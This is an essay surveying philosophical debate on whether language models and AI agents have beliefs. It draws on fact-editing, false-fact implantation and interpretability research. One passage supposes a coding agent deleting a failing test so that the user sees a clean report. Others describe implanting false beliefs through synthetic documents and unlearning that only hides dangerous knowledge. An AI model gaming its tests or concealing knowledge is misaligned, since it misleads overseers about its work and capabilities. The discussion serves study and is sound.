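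On Egan's "minimalist" reading of folk psychology, beliefs are internal states with contents and typical causes and effects, and we need not assume anything about how they are built. Children can attribute beliefs to other people by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have any views about how the mind stores beliefs. On this reading, folk psychology would be false only in bizarre circumstances, such as if most "people" were robots and Martian scientists produced all their words and movements by remote control. Such a robot might behave exactly like a person, but its behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own.

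If Egan is right, being a distributed network does not by itself rule out a language model having beliefs. The model also differs from the robot because its outputs come from its own weights and activations. But to have beliefs, it would still need internal states that do what beliefs do.

Egan's reply leaves a difficulty. If Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train are spread over the same connections, something must make it true that one was active and the other idle. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offered a counterexample to the assumption that when a set of units and connections is active, everything it encodes is active too. Egan describes their example as a very simple distributed network in which someone can add or delete a single representation. The counterexample works only if the features that act separately are also the distributed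 ones. If the separable features are local, and the distributed ones never act separately, then the network isn't the kind that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind. At best, a small network like this shows that distributed storage and discrete causes are compatible. Only experiments can show whether language models combine them.

### People and models are separate cases

Ramsey and colleagues asked what would follow if networks were good models of human memory. That is a different question from whether a trained network has beliefs of its own. An octopus is a poor model of human memory too, but that doesn't settle whether it believes anything.

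Eliminativism could therefore be true of people and false of models, or the reverse. Suppose belief does require separately stored states. If the brain stores beliefs as sentence-like items, as defenders of a "language of thought" hold, and language models store nothing separately, then people have beliefs and models don't. But if human memory stores many facts across the same connections, as Network A does, and engineers learn to find and replace single facts in a language model, then folk psychology describes models better than it describes people.

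Some of the earlier arguments depend on the human brain or on human behaviour. Churchland's complaint that beliefs don't fit into neuroscience is about brains, and anyone who wants to extend it to models has to show that beliefs don't fit what researchers find inside them. His complaints about sleep and mental illness don't carry over at all. Jenson's evidence that words and actions conflict came from human participants, so researchers have to test separately whether different measures of a model's beliefs agree. The main defence of folk psychology is that it predicts people well, and that defence also needs new evidence before it can apply to models.

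Other arguments carry over more easily. Churchland pointed out that infants can't learn to manage beliefs by managing beliefs. Pretraining poses a similar problem because it starts with random weights, when the network contains nothing anyone would call a belief. Stich's worry about describing the beliefs of people unlike us doesn't depend on the brain, and language models are more unlike us than anyone he discussed.

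An eliminativist about language models also avoids the charge of self-refutation. A person who asserts that language models have no beliefs expresses a belief, but this involves no contradiction because the assertion is only about models.

The argument from networks carries over most directly, because language models are networks. Researchers can now test whether these models meet the other conditions, such as storing nothing separately and having units that mean nothing.

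### Adding one fact and removing another

It isn't obvious what would count as a language model losing one belief, as Henry did, because beliefs rarely change entirely alone. Egan notes that if Henry forgets he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. Similarly, if an engineer gets a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, its travel advice should change, but it should still place the Louvre in Paris. If the model only completes one sentence differently, the engineer hasn't changed its belief.

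*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an early attempt by Meng and colleagues (2022) to locate and edit facts stored in GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in the middle layers mattered most. They then changed the weights at one such place so that the model would associate the Eiffel Tower with a different city. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to it. The edits usually carried over to rewordings of the same fact and left unrelated facts unchanged, though there were exceptions to both.

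In 2023, Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that they could change a fact about as well by editing places where the search hadn't located it. Budding suggests that different layers may have overlapping functions, so that a single fact is represented across several of them.

This kind of editing has done worse on stricter tests. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared it with two other ways of giving a model a false fact, stating the fact in the prompt and synthetic document finetuning. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes documents that take the false fact for granted, and researchers then train the target model on them.

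They measured how deeply the model believed the fact in three ways:

- whether it used the fact in related tasks, including rough numerical estimates several steps of reasoning away
- whether it kept to the fact when it examined its own claims or when someone challenged it
- whether its activations for the fact resembled those for things it had learned in the ordinary way, according to a probe.

Neither simple prompting nor targeted editing implanted the fact deeply. A convincing prompt could get a model to use the fact where it was relevant, but the model did not treat it as knowledge. The synthetic documents often produced something that behaved like ordinary knowledge, though they were less successful with facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

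The evidence for propositional modularity is mixed. Altering one place in the network gave shallow results, while letting training change the network wherever it needed to gave deeper ones, which is roughly what we should expect if a fact is spread widely. But the outcome was still a new belief, or something like one, which is what Henry's case requires. The trouble with basic facts isn't evidence against belief either, because people also resist a claim when accepting it would mean giving up many of their other beliefs.

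It is harder to rule out that the model has learned to write as though the fact were true without believing it. Such a model would also use the fact in related tasks, and might defend it under questioning.

Implanting a false fact may also affect how a model handles unrelated subjects. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* compares models trained on false facts with models trained on neutral information. Activations in the models trained on false facts separated true from false statements on other subjects less clearly. This doesn't show that the models' other beliefs changed, because the signal may have weakened without changing their answers. Even if those beliefs did change, a person who had read many forged newspapers might also become confused about other subjects.

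Removing knowledge from a model seems harder than adding it. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models trained this way and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. These methods target a whole body of knowledge, so they don't directly test removing one belief. But the results show that a model's failure to produce information is poor evidence that the information is gone.

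Critics of Ramsey and colleagues objected that their networks couldn't be accurate models of people, because we can tell Henry where the keys are without retraining him. A language model can also take in a single fact without retraining. A user can type it into the context window, and the model can use it immediately. But the weights don't change, so the next conversation starts without that fact.

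### What single neurons do

Ramsey and colleagues also required that hidden units stand for nothing in particular. A language model's neurons are the counterparts of Network A's four hidden units, and a few years ago many researchers would have said they met this condition. Anthropic (2023), the company that develops Claude, described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One of its examples was a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

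Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread such evidence. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape shared by cats' faces and cars, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames much of the remaining mess on flaws in the network's design and on weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports Cammarata's overall estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

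Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, but some researchers are more sceptical. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the leading models work.

Other studies give the hypothesis some support. Researchers who had given up on neurons often trained a second network to pick out more meaningful units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description using a model's own neurons can be just as sparse, meaning it needs equally few units. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested one model by keeping only its most active neurons for each token, 320 of the 4,096 in the specialised parts of each layer that the model was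 using. With the rest switched off, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

In 23 other tests, each on a different open model, inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error and got less clear results. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest only 21.5 per cent, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token. Even if we can read every neuron, each prediction involves a great many of them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders can't tell whether the findings hold for commercial models whose designs are secret.

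The work most relevant to belief is Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), done at Anthropic. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

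In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron adds "John" when the text is about either the author of the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. This neuron isn't a belief, just as the word "John" isn't a sentence. It contributes to two otherwise unrelated facts, which fits part of what Ramsey and colleagues said about Network A, where each unit helped to store many propositions.

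But unlike Network A's units, this neuron means something on its own. Language models seem to spread facts across many units that we can often interpret one by one, and the 1990 argument wasn't about networks like that. Ramsey and colleagues allowed that if individual units stand for features, a strong connection between two of them might represent a proposition. A fact in a language model might be a set of paths between interpretable neurons, and Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several such paths. If we could list the paths for "the morning train is out of service" and check whether they were active when the model accused the butler, we could answer Clouseau's question. This would be the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine their case. But the paths for different facts might overlap too much for this to work. For example, switching off the "John"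 neuron could well affect both the Gospel and the password cracker.

The 1990 argument therefore doesn't show that language models lack beliefs. At least one of its conditions seems not to hold for language models, and even if they all held, the conclusion wouldn't follow if Egan is right about what folk psychology requires. But no one has shown that models have beliefs as separate from one another as Clouseau's are supposed to be.

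### Tacit knowledge

Budding proposes a less demanding concept, tacit knowledge, which comes from the philosopher Martin Davies and lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program with a database has explicit knowledge that Paris is the capital of France if the database has an entry for that fact. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs conforms to the rule "pointy ears mean cat", but it may conform equally well to "slit pupils mean cat", and its answers alone may not show which rule it uses, if it uses either. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when no entry contains the rule, but something inside the system corresponds to it and guides what the system does.

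Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. It must be causally systematic, so that a single internal mechanism handles all the inputs that concern the same fact. Those inputs must also share some property that sends them to that mechanism. Researchers can test for a common mechanism by interfering with the network. Changing the response to one sentence about the Eiffel Tower will leave the others unchanged if the network has memorised each response separately, but they should all change together if one mechanism handles them.

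Davies thought that distributed networks fail the third condition. A network's pattern for "coffee" is slightly different in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee", so nothing is common to all the inputs about coffee. Budding relaxes the condition. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar patterns, and that may be enough for the same mechanism to process them. Budding treats the 2022 editing results as preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge, because an edit to one sentence usually changed the answers to its paraphrases.

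Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this evidence is limited. If a targeted edit changes the model's responses to paraphrases but doesn't implant the fact deeply, the edited mechanism probably doesn't account for everything the model does with the fact. That makes it harder to call the mechanism a belief, but it is less of a problem for Budding. Philosophers who separate tacit knowledge from belief often do so because tacit knowledge serves a narrow purpose, such as forming grammatical sentences, whereas a person can use a belief for almost anything.

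### Churchland's maps

Churchland proposed his own replacement for belief, which he developed largely by thinking about artificial networks. Brown (2026) argues in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* that this replacement applies to language models whether or not artificial networks are good models of the brain.

We can treat each pattern of activation as a point in a space with one dimension for every unit. Network A's pattern for "Dogs have fur" (21, 75, 73, 12) is a point in a four-dimensional space. Training arranges the space so that similar things lie close together. In a network that has learned to classify faces as male or female, typical male faces occupy one region, typical female faces another, and ambiguous faces fall near the border. On this view, the space is a kind of map, concepts are regions of it, and thinking is movement between points. If a blurred photograph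 still produces a point in the right region, the network has made a simple inference.

Brown argues that the many people who say language models can't really reason or know anything tend to assume that reasoning goes step by step through sentences. Brown adds that if Churchland is right, humans don't reason that way either. Churchland's eliminativist theory therefore gives us grounds for saying that language models know things, but not that they have beliefs as folk psychology describes them.

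Ramsey and colleagues' point about kangaroos applies to positions too, because a model occupies a position only while it is processing a text. The map lasts longer because it depends on the weights. Churchland's picture therefore has something like the distinction between standing and occurrent states, but it has no obvious place for taking something to be true. A model needs much the same map of cities and countries to consider whether Lyon is the capital of France as to deny it. Network A had an output unit used only to separate true propositions from false ones, whereas a language model has to predict the next token in false sentences as well as true ones.

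## Which theories of belief count language models as believers?

Whether a language model has beliefs depends on what a belief is, and the fact that the model is a distributed network alone doesn't settle the question. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, divides theories of belief into deep and shallow ones. Deep theories, such as representationalism, locate beliefs in a system's internal states. Shallow theories, such as dispositionalism and interpretationism, treat a belief more like a character trait, which very different internal workings could produce.

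The answer may also differ between a bare model, which is just the trained network, and an agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it do things such as search the web, edit files or run programs. Some agents also keep information from one conversation to the next.

### Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires

Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. We take the physical stance when we apply the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume that a thing will do what its makers, or evolution, designed it to do. We take the intentional stance when we work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its senses, needs and history, and expect it to act rationally. For example, a dehydrated animal that can see a pond should want to drink and believe that there is water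 in front of it, so we expect it to walk to the pond unless it also believes that a predator is nearby. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively from the intentional stance and could not feasibly do as well in another way.

Frankish argues that chatbots seem to meet this condition. Nobody could predict a chatbot's answer by tracing electrical impulses through its computers. From the design stance, we can predict that the chatbot will reply appropriately, but not what it will say. Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and it said no. We can predict that "no" if we suppose that ChatGPT believes the wedding was in Berdychiv and wants to be helpful. Even on this generous approach, Frankish credits models with few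 kinds of mental state and only one kind of intentional action.

ChatGPT's answers were true, which makes them weaker evidence of belief than a mistake would be. Anyone who knows about Balzac's life could predict them without referring to ChatGPT's beliefs, just as they could predict what a good encyclopedia contains. But if a model named the wrong town for the wedding, and its other answers about the wedding all fitted that town, we could predict those answers only by attributing a false belief to the model. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents often behaved roughly this way.

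Dennett's condition may count too many systems as believers. He was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer. Because it can't tell rooms from boilers, it can't believe that the room is too hot, but at most that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified property. A chess computer also qualifies, since its opponents have to consider whether it wants their bishop or expects them to trade a queen for a knight. Dennett accepted such cases because he saw no principled line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that are merely convenient to describe as having them.

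Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives a different reply. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern one game, and it can't use them for anything else. A language model's belief-like states cover almost every subject that people write about. The model can combine them, and in an agent they guide actions. Humans and models may therefore share something worth studying that chess computers lack. This reply adds to Dennett's theory, because it depends on how widely a system can use its beliefs as well as on how well they predict its behaviour.

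Behaviour may also fit more than one interpretation. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. It may believe that the test is faulty and want the program to work, or it may believe that the test is sound and want the user to see a clean report. Asking it to write a new test could give us more evidence. But *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, draws on Quine and Davidson to argue that incompatible sets of attitudes may fit all the evidence equally well. It challenges Chalmers's goal of "thought logging", or keeping a running record of what an AI system believes, wants and intends. If several records fit equally well, there may be no correct one.

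People's behaviour raises the same problem, as Dennett accepted. Indeterminacy is therefore a reason to doubt interpretationism, or to look inside the system for more evidence, rather than a reason to deny that models in particular have beliefs.

### Unstable answers and long plans

Instability is a more serious difficulty for models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) call it potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein quote a definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it, along with your other beliefs, were true. If a slight change in a question leads a model to behave very differently, it is hard to say what desire its behaviour would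 satisfy.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one instance wants to beat you at chess while another, writing a poem, has no interest in the game. This would explain differences between conversations, but not contradictions within one. Alternatively, the model might have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe. That would explain the instability, but it could explain almost any answer. An interpretationist who relies on it needs other evidence of what the model believes, such as what it does when there is nobody to please.

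Some evidence suggests that models form and follow plans. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study by Mei and colleagues (2024), in which an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously been the player who receives the offer. This suggests some grasp of the other player's position, although the model could also have picked up the pattern from its training text.

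Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the question open. They point out that users set the agents' goals, that agents start each session with no memory of the last, and that an agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions rather than a single set of goals.

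The complaint about users seems weak, since an employee can have beliefs while working towards someone else's goal. The complaint about memory does not apply to agents that keep information between sessions. The patchwork complaint is harder to dismiss. If an agent's goals change whenever we reword its instructions, its beliefs will also be hard to work out, because we infer them from how it pursues those goals.

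### From answering a question to having beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can settle whether language models have beliefs without first choosing a theory of belief. They start from the observation that ChatGPT, when asked for the capital of France, understands the question and answers it. They then argue that whatever reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that whatever knows something also believes it. On their view, answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that models are full cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and plans.

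They treat answering questions as evidence of a mind, not as all there is to having one. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent is no reason to change our minds. They argue that philosophers' imaginary cases of mindless systems that talk like people likewise don't weaken the evidence that ChatGPT understands us.

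Critics can deny that a model knows things just because it answers questions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that we can learn things from a dictionary, or from animal tracks in the snow, without thinking that the dictionary or the snow knows anything. A model might carry information in the same way. Cappelen and Dever can reply that dictionaries don't respond to questions or corrections. When a user tells ChatGPT that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, it admits the mistake and changes its answer.

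They also consider Adam, who agrees that Claude correctly answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They object that we test students on the assumption that correct answers show knowledge. If Claude knew nothing, its success would be luck, and Adam would have no reason to consult it again.

That last step is too quick. We rely on pocket calculators without supposing they know arithmetic, because we know engineers designed them to calculate correctly. If a calculator "answers" when we press the keys, answering doesn't require belief. If only an agent with intentions can answer, a sceptic will deny that anyone has observed a model doing so. Cappelen and Dever would reply that we don't scan people's brains before deciding they have answered us. But we already have good reason to think people have beliefs, whereas the argument is supposed to establish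 that the model has them.

### Dispositions and belief*

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a form of dispositionalism on which belief depends only on a broad pattern of responses, not on a system's machinery. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them, and think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys them. The pattern can have exceptions. Someone who believes the dungarees are hideous might wear them for that very reason, to put off a suitor.

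This suggests that the model that played a geographer could believe that Paris was the capital even though it denied that Paris had ever been one. A person with that belief would say the same thing in that game. The denial would count against the belief only if the model also gave wrong answers when no game called for them.

Schwitzgebel defends his view by asking why we care about beliefs. Suppose your friends Trina and Jordan react to plaid dungarees in exactly the same way, but very different mechanisms produce their reactions. You would want a word for what they have in common, and you would use it more than any word that applied to only one of them. Some philosophers object that a scientific account should describe the underlying mechanisms. Schwitzgebel replies that this would give us a science of human belief, or mammalian belief, and would rule out belief in other systems before anyone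 had examined them.

However, his view doesn't make today's models full believers. The pattern includes conscious experiences, such as surprise and inner speech, and he notes that most scientists and members of the public think AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious. A system with no experiences could be at best an in-between case. He expects disagreement about machine consciousness to last for a long time, so he introduces "belief*", pronounced with the asterisk, which leaves consciousness out. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

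- consistently says so when someone asks
- often says so when the fact is relevant to something else it is writing
- rarely denies it, claims not to know it, or denies something that plainly follows from it
- commonly draws conclusions from it when they matter to what it is about to write
- keeps these tendencies unless it receives new evidence against the claim.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply it said iron, gave iron the wrong atomic number, and then concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. He concluded that the models probably had no beliefs* on these subjects, though their answers about the capital of France were stable enough to qualify. Newer models may do better, but researchers still have to check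 one subject at a time. No sharp line separates unstable answers from beliefs*, and Schwitzgebel thinks the stability required should depend on why we are asking.

Belief* is especially useful for robots. Suppose a nursing robot leaves pills in a drawer and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time it rolls to the old drawer, finds nothing and asks whether anybody has moved them. The natural explanation is that it thought the pills were still there. We can't explain its route by where the pills really are, so this is better evidence of belief* than a true answer about Balzac. Schwitzgebel expects that people will eventually drop the asterisk and that the word "believe" will change its meaning.

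### Representations that guide action

For a representationalist, the right behaviour is not enough without the right internal representation. Goldstein and Levinstein check models against five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. The internal states should:

- carry information about the world
- affect what the system does
- support reasoning of a familiar kind
- have a structure that mirrors what they represent
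- result from a process of selection.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of all 64 squares from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Every game starts with one of four moves, and the model did equally well on games that started with a move left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

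Goldstein and Levinstein also find evidence for the other conditions. Interfering with a model's internal states changes its output, and studies of colour and direction have found that models' representations are arranged much like the things they represent. They count training as a form of selection because it favours internal states that help with prediction. They conclude that models have robust representations of the world.

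A representation may still not be a belief. Othello-GPT could use the same internal board to work out legal moves in a real game or an imaginary one. To count as a belief, a representation must also guide the system's behavior in a reasonably stable way, and Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence on that is inconclusive. A representationalist might also require the model to mark some contents as true and use that mark when deciding what to write. Researchers disagree about whether any model does this, and about which criteria make an internal state a belief.

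Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists. We have much less evidence about models' behaviour than about people's, but researchers can record and alter everything inside a model, which they can't do with a brain.

Some representationalists set conditions for belief that language models almost certainly don't meet. Shevlin describes an account by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum on which people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when they meet evidence against them, and hold them more strongly over time. These may be laws of human psychology, but it doesn't follow that every believer must obey them. Shevlin compares them to the light-sensitive cells in eyes, which have opposite electrical responses to light in vertebrates and insects. Although a theory of vertebrate vision should mention this difference, a theory of animal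 vision should cover both kinds of cell.

### Contact with a world that can correct the model

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argues that a bare model has no beliefs because it has no way to check its words against the world. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look at a map or ask someone who has been there. A bare model computes which words are likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Shanahan thinks knowing which word comes next is quite different from knowing a fact. We all know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that we know *that* twinkle twinkle little. Similarly, when we say that an encyclopedia contains the fact about Burundi, we don't mean that the encyclopedia believes it.

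His objection is to the bare model, and he objects less to the larger systems people build around it. He considers the word "belief" a little less misleading for a chatbot that looks things up and corrects its answer when it finds a mistake. He is more cautious about models that merely accept images, since a model may say "dog" because there is a kennel in the picture. Robots are more like us in this respect, but the ones he discusses use language only for a narrow set of tasks. People learn to speak while living and working with others in a shared world, and he thinks this difference should make us careful even about robots.

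Agents now have more contact with the world than a chatbot that consults an encyclopedia. When a coding agent runs a program, the result doesn't depend on what anyone has written about the program. If the program fails, the agent can read the error message and revise its explanation of the fault. That seems to be the kind of correction Shanahan asks for, at least for claims about the program. The agent still depends on documents for claims about Balzac's wedding, as people do.

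The philosopher Grace Helton defends a related condition, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss: a state is a belief only if the system that has it can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. She argues that believers ought to give up a belief when they meet such evidence, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they can't do. Since a model's weights stay fixed after training, this condition seems to rule out belief in language models altogether.

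Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence in their context window. If you correct a model, its activations and its later answers can change, even though its weights don't. They suggest that models might therefore have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones. The weights would still store representations that influence what the model writes, but those representations would not be beliefs. This distinction is less clear for an agent with a memory, because it can save a correction and read it in the next conversation, so the saved text functions partly like a dispositional belief.

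### Whether a model's states are supposed to be true

Hofweber and colleagues consider an argument that grants models representations but denies them beliefs. Truth is the standard that beliefs have to meet. I can imagine that I am the head chef at a French restaurant without doing anything wrong, but if I falsely believe it, my belief is defective, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen.

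Pretraining sets a different standard. An internal state works properly if it helps the model predict the next token, whether or not it represents the world accurately. A model might predict its training text most efficiently by using a simple, false picture of the world, and that picture would still be working properly. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only pretraining do not generally have beliefs.

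One might object that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, and people still have beliefs. If accurate representations can acquire the function of being true because they help an animal survive, perhaps they can also acquire it because they help a model predict text. To answer this, Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain why the two kinds of selection differ.

They don't extend their conclusion to all models. Developers often fine-tune models by rewarding truthful answers, which can give the internal states a new function. Training on text chosen for its truth might do the same, as might adding a camera or other source of perception. They admit that the connection with truth may be indirect, since human raters reward answers they believe to be true, but similar doubts apply to human perception.

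Their main question is when a system ought to be coherent. People should not believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. Text on the internet contains many contradictions, so a pretrained model that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. But a model trained to be truthful falls under the norm of consistency, because two contradictory statements can't both be true. Such a model is irrational if it contradicts itself, whereas a toaster can't be irrational because the norm doesn't apply to it.

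Norms of probability require one more step, because a model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to propositions. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and defining its credence in p as

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability that the model gives to answers that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for answers that disagree. If it gives 0.6 to agreement, 0.2 to disagreement and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Its credence that p is false should then be 0.25, which a researcher can check by asking about that separately. The definition doesn't work for a model that lies, because it assumes that the model's answers are sincere.

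### Attempts to explain the behaviour away

Sceptics often argue that we don't need beliefs to explain what models do. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply to two arguments of this kind.

One argument against counting models as believers is based on their mistakes. If a student does well on their own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect that they have memorised the answers. Models similarly fail at tasks that should be easy for a system with the ability in question. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a failure can have other causes. Models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters, so the mistake is more a problem of input than of reasoning.

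People also make mistakes that don't reflect what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although they know the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer to a version where the mother dies instead.

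These comparisons show that one odd answer isn't enough reason to deny that a model believes something. They help less when the failures are widespread. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence against a mental state. They add that people disagree about how much a state can differ from its human version before it stops being the same state.

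The other argument is that if a model is only multiplying matrices or predicting tokens, we may not need beliefs to explain what it does. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that we can explain a person's behaviour by their neurons and still explain it by their beliefs. "It predicts the next token" also fits any output, so we can't use it to work out what a model will say, as we can with "It believes that the wedding was in Berdychiv".

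They concede that the argument is stronger against some mental states than others. Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, and this may fully explain why models describe experiences too. Shevlin is similarly cautious about what models say about themselves. When Anthropic had an instance of Claude run a vending business in its offices, the instance said it would make deliveries in a blue blazer and a red tie, though it had no body. A model's statement that it believes something is therefore poor evidence that it does, and how it uses the information elsewhere is better evidence.

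### Leaner kinds of belief

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a position between full belief and none. If a model has an internal state with the content that Paris is the capital of France, and that state has the causes and effects that the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought beliefs must have, they call it an "F-belief". Human beliefs may involve more, such as emotion and self-awareness, but Grzankowski and colleagues hold that an F-belief is still a real mental state. Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts about whether representations guide action apply here too, because a state without the right effects would not be an F-belief.

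Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" and says that a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it. Interpretationists would say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers doesn't claim that his definition captures real belief. People can therefore ask whether an agent quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, and predict which software libraries it will use, without first agreeing on a theory of mind. The definition still shares interpretationism's problem that several interpretations can fit the same behaviour equally well.

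A critic objects that "quasi-" makes models sound like slightly inferior believers, when they may closely resemble people in one context and behave bizarrely in another. On this view, we should describe the differences in each context rather than assume a familiar core beneath them. Chalmers answers that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, and that a model lacks them on subjects where it is inconsistent. That is a good reason to think models have some quasi-beliefs, but it doesn't tell a user where the consistent core ends, which is the critic's worry. People may also go from leaving open whether a model's beliefs are real to assuming that they aren't.

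Shevlin would replace the yes-or-no question with several scales. States can differ in how far they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other information and how much emotion they involve. Human beliefs vary in these ways. People hold religious and political convictions with strong feeling, but easily change their minds about where they left their glasses. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet often fail to connect this idea with the rest of what they think. Some philosophers place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination.

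What a model picks up during a conversation might score high on how well it combines with other information, low on how long it lasts, and perhaps zero on emotion. This profile is more informative than a "yes" or "no", but someone who needs to know whether a model lied still has to decide which scales matter for lying and how high the scores must be.

### Verdicts on a bare model and an agent

The table applies each condition to a bare model and to an agent with tools and memory. Some verdicts are the philosophers' own, and the rest follow from the conditions they set.

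| Theory | Condition for belief | Bare model | Agent with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's interpretationism | Beliefs and desires predict its behaviour better than any other practical method | Yes, where its answers are stable | Yes, with more behaviour to predict, though several interpretations may fit |
| Cappelen and Dever's argument | It understands and answers questions, which is evidence of belief | Yes, if it reliably answers questions | Yes |
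| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | It is disposed to act, think and feel as a believer would | In-between at best, unless it is conscious | In-between at best, unless it is conscious |
| Schwitzgebel's belief* | It has the right dispositions, leaving out consciousness | Yes for well-known facts, no where its answers wobble | Yes in more cases, including facts about its surroundings |
| Representationalism, as Goldstein and Levinstein apply it | Internal representations guide its reasoning and action | It has representations, but their role is undecided | Undecided, with more actions to test |
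| Shanahan's condition | It can check its claims against the world and revise them | No | Closer, especially for claims it can test |
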